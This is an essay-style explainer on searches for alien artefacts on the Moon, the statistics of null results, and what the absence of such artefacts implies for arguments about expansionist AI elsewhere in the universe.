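The last step is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the scatter among natural images followed a normal curve, about 100 in 80,000 would be that extreme in the relevant direction by chance. Arkhipov had also used a rougher version of the same measurement to choose the images, so the final test was not independent of the selection.

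Most of the 128 features were clusters of roughly rectangular hollows, typically 1 to 3 kilometres across. Arkhipov suggested that underground chambers might have collapsed there, and compared them with human plans for buried lunar bases. He acknowledged that some or all of the features could be geological.

A referee complained that Arkhipov had tried no explanation except alien artefacts. This was not quite fair, because the alignment test does check for a natural cause. Arkhipov also argued that fractures could not easily explain why round and rectangular hollows of the same size sit side by side. But ruling out one kind of fracture leaves many other natural causes. He replied to the referee that archaeologists do not theorise about natural explanations either, but go and dig: "To find, we must search." That is a good reason to look more closely, but a poor defence of the catalogue as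 evidence. An odd rectangle in a field has a fair chance of being a wall because archaeologists dig where they already know people have lived, and we have no such knowledge about the Moon.

The referee suggested that Arkhipov publish the technique without discussing the ruins. That would have been useful, because researchers could test the method on terrain known to be natural and see how often it gives a false positive.

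### Searching the LRO images

Davies and Wagner (2013), in *Searching for alien artifacts on the moon*, proposed searching the much sharper LRO pictures. They thought the chance of finding anything was "exceedingly low", but argued that cost should matter more than plausibility when choosing a search, and the orbiter was taking the pictures anyway. They suggested looking for messages, scientific instruments, rubbish and traces of mining or construction. Large solar panels near the poles would be among the easiest things to see, and nobody had noticed any in the good images of those regions.

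The amount of material makes a full search difficult. Each image has 500 million pixels, and a person needs 30 minutes to an hour to examine one closely enough to find something like an old lunar lander. Davies and Wagner expected full coverage to need about a million images, which would take one person 250 to 500 years at 2,000 working hours a year. They considered sharing the work among tens of thousands of volunteers, or using software. Wagner had written a program that searched for pits at 200 images an hour, fast enough to cover a million in about seven months, but such a program finds only the kinds of feature it was written to detect.

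The Moon Zoo project asked volunteers to mark features in LRO images. Pinault checked the results against the known positions of Apollo equipment and found that the volunteers had missed most of it and had often marked shadows and natural formations instead.

He therefore trained YOLO-ET, which his group also uses on microscopic grains, to recognise spacecraft. He started with 125 pictures of the six Apollo landing sites and made more by rotating, flipping and cropping them. In tests, the network detected 80% of the Apollo landing modules and also recognised Luna 16, a Soviet lander. The Apollo tests used familiar hardware at the same six sites, so the Luna 16 result is more informative, though it is only one case.

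Luna 9 is a harder test. In 1966 it became the first spacecraft to land softly on the Moon, but nobody knows exactly where it is. Its capsule was about 60 centimetres across, roughly one pixel in a typical sharp LRO image. Pinault reported two candidates in his thesis, which the network scored at 61% and 43% confidence. He published the search with Ian Crawford and Hajime Yano in January 2026, in a paper whose title The Debrief gives as "Possible identification of the Luna 9 Moon landing site". Smithsonian Magazine quoted him as saying, "At the least, we have detected an unknown artifact."

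That was premature, because there is a rival site. *AI helps find new clues in the 60-year search for Luna 9* (2026) describes how Vitaly Egorov, a science communicator, matched hills and boulders in Luna 9's panoramas to the view from orbit. His site is about 25 kilometres from the Soviet coordinates. According to Scientific American's *Space archaeologists may have found a long-lost Soviet lander on the moon*, images with a resolution of 25 centimetres could in theory show the lander's body and its four petal-shaped antennas. The Debrief expected India's Chandrayaan-2 orbiter to provide a check soon afterwards, but nobody appears to have announced confirmation of either site.

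Luna 9 shows how hard it is to find a small object on the Moon. People know when it landed, roughly where, and what it looks like, but after sixty years they still disagree about which pixels in images of the Moon show it. An alien derelict of the same size, whose shape and location are unknown, would be much harder to find.

### How long an artefact stays visible

Regolith eventually buries even large objects on the lunar surface. Davies and Wagner estimate that dust would coat an instrument within a few hundred years, though a dome or a solar array might remain visible for millions. An object a few tens of metres across could take hundreds of millions of years to disappear, and later impacts might uncover it again.

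Direct hits are another danger. Davies and Wagner mention that an Apollo seismometer detected about one grapefruit-sized meteoroid a month within 350 kilometres. At that rate, an object 10 metres square would be hit about once every 300 million years. Smaller, more frequent impacts would wear it down in the meantime.

Photographs can give only limited evidence that no alien object ever reached the Moon. Pinault hopes to recognise artefacts that arrived in roughly the last 100 million years. If a single object arrived at a random time in the past 4 billion years, there is a 2.5% chance that it arrived within that period. If we began with a 50% chance that such an object had arrived, finding nothing in a flawless search of the entire surface would lower it only to 49.4%. If the object stayed recognisable for 400 million years, the chance would fall to 47.4%.

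Photographs are much better at testing for recent arrivals than for older ones, which somebody would have to look for underground. Davies and Wagner recommend searching lava tubes, natural tunnels where an object could lie almost indefinitely without being hit or covered. An orbiter cannot see into them, so searching them would take a mission to the surface.

### The sceptics' case, and Benford's reply

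Sceptics can object that, because artefacts may be buried or destroyed, a search may take a lot of effort and still show very little. They can also point out that people who search for anomalies nearly always find some. Vidal and colleagues discuss angular structures on the floor of the crater Paracelsus C, which some writers think deserve exploration as possible artefacts. The structures are most likely natural, and people readily see walls and faces in rough terrain.

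A dispute over old photographic plates shows how hard it can be to settle such a case. On a plate from April 1950, before anyone had launched a satellite, Villarroel's team found nine points of light that were absent from a plate taken half an hour earlier. The team has argued that such flashes could be sunlight glinting off objects in orbit, partly because fewer seem to occur in the Earth's shadow. Other astronomers attribute the points to flaws in the emulsion, and Watters and colleagues challenged the shadow argument in a 2026 paper.

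When real artefacts are rare, false alarms can far outnumber real detections. Suppose that one Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter image in a million shows an artefact, and that a detector catches 80% of real ones but wrongly flags 1% of ordinary images. It would flag about 10,000 images in every million, and each flagged image would have about a 1 in 12,500 chance of showing an artefact. An anomaly in a photograph is therefore a reason to take a better photograph, but it is very weak evidence of an artefact.

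The starting probability may also be tiny. Someone who gives an artefact on the Moon a one-in-a-million chance has no reason to raise that estimate just because nobody has searched well enough to rule one out. Since $1-C$ is never greater than one, a null result can only lower the odds or leave them unchanged.

James Benford replies that SETA at least involves falsifiable claims about definite places. A visit to a particular asteroid can disprove the claim that there is a probe on it, whereas a radio search that detects nothing leaves open the possibility that the aliens use another frequency or stopped transmitting long ago. Benford has proposed searching the Moon and the small bodies that share the Earth's orbit around the Sun, some of which come close to us every year. He has also adapted the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilisations we might detect, to artefacts.

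His reply works for claims that specify a size, a place and an age. A search could refute the claim that a bright 10-metre object has lain on the lunar surface for the past million years, but not the claim that there is an artefact somewhere in the Solar System, because a believer can always propose a smaller or more deeply buried one. Of the claims that a search could refute, those about large, recent objects on the Moon are the easiest to test, since the photographs already exist.

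## Does the objection weaken inferences about expansion by AI?

Arkhipov does not appear to have written about artificial intelligence, but others can use his argument against a common inference about it. The inference is that advanced AI elsewhere must be rare, short-lived or content not to expand, because it would otherwise have expanded and we see no expansion. The objection is strong if the expansion would have been small and quiet, but very weak if it would have consumed everything in reach.

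### From self-copying probes to AI

AI was part of the reasoning from the start. *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox* (2016) quotes Frank Tipler, who in 1980 described the probe he had in mind as "a self-replicating universal constructor with intelligence comparable to the human level".

Tipler (2007) restated the argument in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*. Once a civilisation has computer programs as intelligent as people, it can send one to the nearest star in 40,000 years on a rocket no better than ours. The probe then builds copies of itself from asteroids and sends them to other stars, where they do the same. The civilisation pays for only one probe, and Tipler calculated that probes would reach every star system in the Galaxy within 100 million years. That figure looks too low, because at 40,000 years for every four light-years, a straight crossing of the Galaxy would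 take more than 900 million years. But the Galaxy is over ten billion years old, so the probes would still have had plenty of time. At a tenth of the speed of light, they would need only a few million years.

Tipler thought that almost any motive would lead somebody to launch the probe, whether curiosity, a wish for contact, or the need to leave before the home star dies. He concluded that if other civilisations existed, their probes would be here. In Ornstein's (1982) summary of the argument in *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, the Galaxy would be so full of these machines that we could not have missed them.

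Later writers often put the point in terms of a great filter, the economist Robin Hanson's name for whatever stops nearly all lifeless matter from becoming a lasting, expanding civilisation. Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, proposes that AI is the filter. His main premise is that AI develops much faster than the ability to settle other planets. A civilisation would therefore face AI-driven war or a hostile superintelligence while it still had only one planet, and would emit radio signals for only 100 to 200 years. Under optimistic assumptions about life and intelligence, the number of such civilisations in the Galaxy at any moment is about 0.01 times that lifetime in years, or one to two. Garrett notes that this fits the failure of radio searches to find anything, and that nobody has seen a civilisation that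 spans star systems or galaxies.

The radio silence is weak evidence for such a short lifetime, because even if civilisations lasted 10,000 years, the same formula would give 100 of them, and the nearest would probably still be thousands of light-years away. A superintelligence that killed its makers could also expand by itself, and Garrett acknowledges that machine civilisations would be especially well suited to spreading through the Galaxy. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *We take it for granted that evolution supports expansion* argues that, because we see no alien AIs, AI is a poor candidate for the filter unless it also destroys itself or never expands.

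Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, modelled "grabby" civilisations, which by definition expand at a common speed, visibly change the regions they control, and last until another grabby civilisation displaces them. Civilisations like ours cannot appear inside those regions. The model works the same way whether the expanders are organisms or machines, so it also applies to expansionist AI.

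If a technological species has to get through several very improbable evolutionary steps, most such species should appear much later than we did. Grabby civilisations would explain why we appeared so early, because they will soon fill the universe and leave no room for latecomers. Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe. We should expect even one other, quieter civilisation to have ever existed in our galaxy only if quiet civilisations outnumber grabby ones by more than 10,000 to one. These estimates assume that the improbable steps are real, and Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, notes that other researchers have forcefully challenged that assumption.

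Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, expects AI to expand much less conspicuously. He imagines AI-run industry in space that sends out small probes as observatories and backups. A 10-kilogram probe at 1% of the speed of light has about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, roughly what sunlight delivers to a square kilometre of space near the Earth in nine hours. One launch a year for 10,000 years would reach every star within 100 light-years. Ivliev argues that at least some civilisations would do this because it takes so little energy, and that the lack of any such probe here suggests that no old civilisation near us ever developed the industry to send one.

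### Three different absences

"We see no expansion" can mean that no artefact has ever reached the Earth or Moon, that nobody has taken over the Earth or the Solar System, or that no stars or galaxies look re-engineered. The arguments above rely on different ones:

| Argument | What has to be absent |
|---|---|
| Tipler's probes | Artefacts in the Solar System |
| Garrett's filter | Radio signals and re-engineered stars or galaxies |
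| Grabby civilisations | A takeover here and visibly changed regions elsewhere |
| Ivliev's quiet probes | Artefacts in or near the Solar System |

Arkhipov's objection undermines only the claim about artefacts, because only that claim requires a thorough search of the Earth and Moon. *A novel SETI strategy targeting the solar focal regions* (2013) makes a similar reply to Tipler for the Solar System as a whole. The Solar System has a volume of 5 × 10¹⁴ cubic astronomical units out to the edge of the distant cloud of comets, and nearly all of it is unexplored.

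This is a serious problem for Ivliev's conclusion. The probes he considers would be about as hard to find as the lost Luna 9 lander, and search completeness for objects of that size is close to zero almost everywhere. Ivliev lists probes below our detection limits as a possible explanation, but he prefers the explanation that nobody came, because it does not require every civilisation to stay hidden or show restraint. That may be a good reason to start with a low probability that anyone came, but it is not evidence from a search.

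Tipler's argument still holds for working probes built to make contact. Such a probe would have contacted us by now, and we know without searching that none has. But the argument does not rule out silent or broken probes, which could be almost anywhere.

### Nobody took over the Earth

We know much more about whether aliens ever took over the Earth than about whether they left artefacts on the Moon. Life's unbroken history shows that nobody took over the Earth, and finding a small alien artefact on the Moon would not change that. Crawford thinks this insight gives the Fermi paradox its force.

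The history of life is direct evidence only about the Earth. The other planets and the asteroids are still there, which rules out an expansion that used up the whole Solar System, though not a small mine on an asteroid two billion years ago.

It is harder to say what the absence of a takeover here implies about the rest of the universe. Kipping models any artificial process that spreads between galaxies and leaves them unfit for observers like us. Universe Today's *David Kipping has a new take on the existence of advanced life* gives AI-powered self-reproducing machines as one example. The fraction of galaxies that the process has reached by now is

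$$f = 1 - e^{-k\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the rate at which such processes start in each galaxy, and $k$ depends on how fast they spread and how long ago they could first have started. Suppose that they spread at a tenth of the speed of light and could have started 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang. Then half the universe would be lost by now if just one galaxy in a million had ever started one. At ten times that rate, the loss would be 99.9%. If most of the universe is still untouched, such processes must be extraordinarily rare.

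However, our existence may be poor evidence that most of the universe is untouched. Even if the process had reached 99.9% of the universe, observers like us would appear in the remaining 0.1%, and every one of them would find an untouched planet. Kipping acknowledges this objection and considers giving more weight to possible universes with more observers. If observers arise in proportion to $\lambda$, their number is proportional to $\lambda e^{-k\lambda}$. This is highest at $k\lambda = 1$, when the process has reached 63% of the universe. On that view, we should expect spreading machines to have already taken most of the universe but not to have arrived here.

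We can be confident that no takeover has happened on Earth. But there is no agreed theory of how to reason in such cases, so people can still disagree about how common expansionist AI is elsewhere.

### No re-engineered stars or galaxies

Astronomers can look for expansion elsewhere by searching for waste heat. A civilisation that captured much of a galaxy's starlight would dim its visible light and re-emit the energy as infrared. Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, looked for this in 129 nearby galaxies. They compared each galaxy's brightness in 24 wavelength bands with models of its stars, dust and central black hole, both with and without swarms of solar collectors. They tested the method by adding simulated swarms to the data. In galaxies with little star formation, they could detect swarms that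 captured as little as 4% to 5% of the light.

None of the 129 galaxies needed a swarm to explain its light. If the method never missed a swarm, this result would mean, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 2.3% of galaxies (3 in 129) have one. After allowing for misses, Curtis and colleagues put the limit at 2.6% for swarms that capture a quarter of a galaxy's starlight.

*WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (2026) uses a much larger sample of about 20,000 galaxies. Curtis and colleagues object that its method can only set an upper limit on the waste heat and could never identify a swarm. The study also excludes galaxies whose infrared colours suggest a starburst or a bright central black hole, and a galaxy full of swarms might look like one of these.

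In *Project Hephaistos*, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) used the James Webb Space Telescope to observe two of the project's candidate swarms around individual stars. In both cases, the extra infrared light came from a distant galaxy almost directly behind the star.

Arkhipov's objection does not affect these results, but they have other limits. One is that they depend on how fast a civilisation expands. If a civilisation 100 million light-years away expanded at half the speed of light, we could see it for 100 million years before it arrived. At 99% of the speed of light, we would have only about a million years. Hanson and colleagues therefore argue that an empty sky is strong evidence against slow expanders but much weaker evidence against very fast ones, which would usually be either too far away to see or already here.

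The other limit is that a telescope cannot detect a swarm that fell apart long ago, which only its dust might still reveal.

### Which kinds of AI escape the inference

An AI could have reached the Solar System without our knowing if it sent one small probe to each star and then stopped, or if its probes are dormant or broke down after they arrived. We would know if an AI that turns all available matter into copies of itself had reached the Solar System.

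These cases differ less than they seem to. The asteroid belt's mass is about 2.4 × 10²¹ kg, so a 10-kilogram probe that kept doubling would use it up in 68 doublings. Even at 10,000 years per doubling, that would take less than a million years. If self-replicating probes have been here for longer than that, something must have stopped them from replicating. Ivliev expects careful builders to set strict limits on replication, because uncontrolled probes would endanger them too, but those limits would have to hold in every copy for millions of years.

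Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, suggests instead that replication would fail. No machine copies itself perfectly, and he argues that under realistic limits on resources and lifespan the errors build up until the probes stop working. Each civilisation would then have only a small sphere of probes around it, and we would probably be outside all of them. If Kowald is right, the absence of artefacts here would not show that civilisations are rare.

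AI might also decide not to expand. Ivliev reports a 2026 proposal by the astronomer Sergey Popov that rational AI would reject large-scale expansion if its main motives were prestige and romance. Ivliev replies that backups and scientific observation are rational reasons to expand, and that a single dissenting civilisation could fill a large region. His reply gets stronger as the number of civilisations grows. If there have only ever been three in the Galaxy, it would not be very surprising if none of them had expanded.

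### Could they be hiding?

The zoo hypothesis, that other civilisations are hiding from us, would explain why nobody has taken over the Earth even if many could have. Like Viewing, Crawford thinks the only other plausible explanation is that other civilisations have always been rare. He leans towards rarity because many independent civilisations would have no obvious reason to obey the same rules. Kipping adds that the size of the Galaxy and the finite speed of light make such rules hard to enforce.

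As Crawford points out, even hidden civilisations may be unable to keep their dust from reaching us. Some of it could have left long before they decided to hide. But searching for this dust would be a weak test, because finding none in a cubic metre of regolith would rule out only enormous releases. A hidden civilisation with an industry like ours would easily go undetected.

Crawford also suggests looking at other planets. If telescopes showed that rich biospheres are common but never found any technology, somebody might be hiding it. But we would see the same thing if complex life hardly ever develops technology, so we could not tell which explanation was right.

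### What a find would imply

If laboratories confirmed that a grain in lunar soil was artificial and came from another star, it would show that technology once existed elsewhere. It would not show that its makers had AI, since people produced alloys and paint long before they had computers. It also would not show that they had expanded, because starlight can push a grain out of a planetary system even if its makers never left.

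We could still learn something about scale from the find. Leaks from civilisations like ours would almost certainly leave nothing in a sample of a cubic metre or less, so a grain there would suggest either industry on the scale of planets or somebody who sent dust here on purpose, which would take only about a kilogram of it. Dust sent on purpose would be much more relevant to Tipler's argument, because it would mean that something like his probes had arrived without taking over.

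A grain would also make the great filter less likely to come before technology, since technology would have arisen at least twice. We would have more reason to think that something usually stops technological civilisations from expanding visibly. Garrett's hostile AI would become more plausible, but so would war, Kowald's copying errors and a lack of interest in other stars, and we could not tell from the grain which was responsible.
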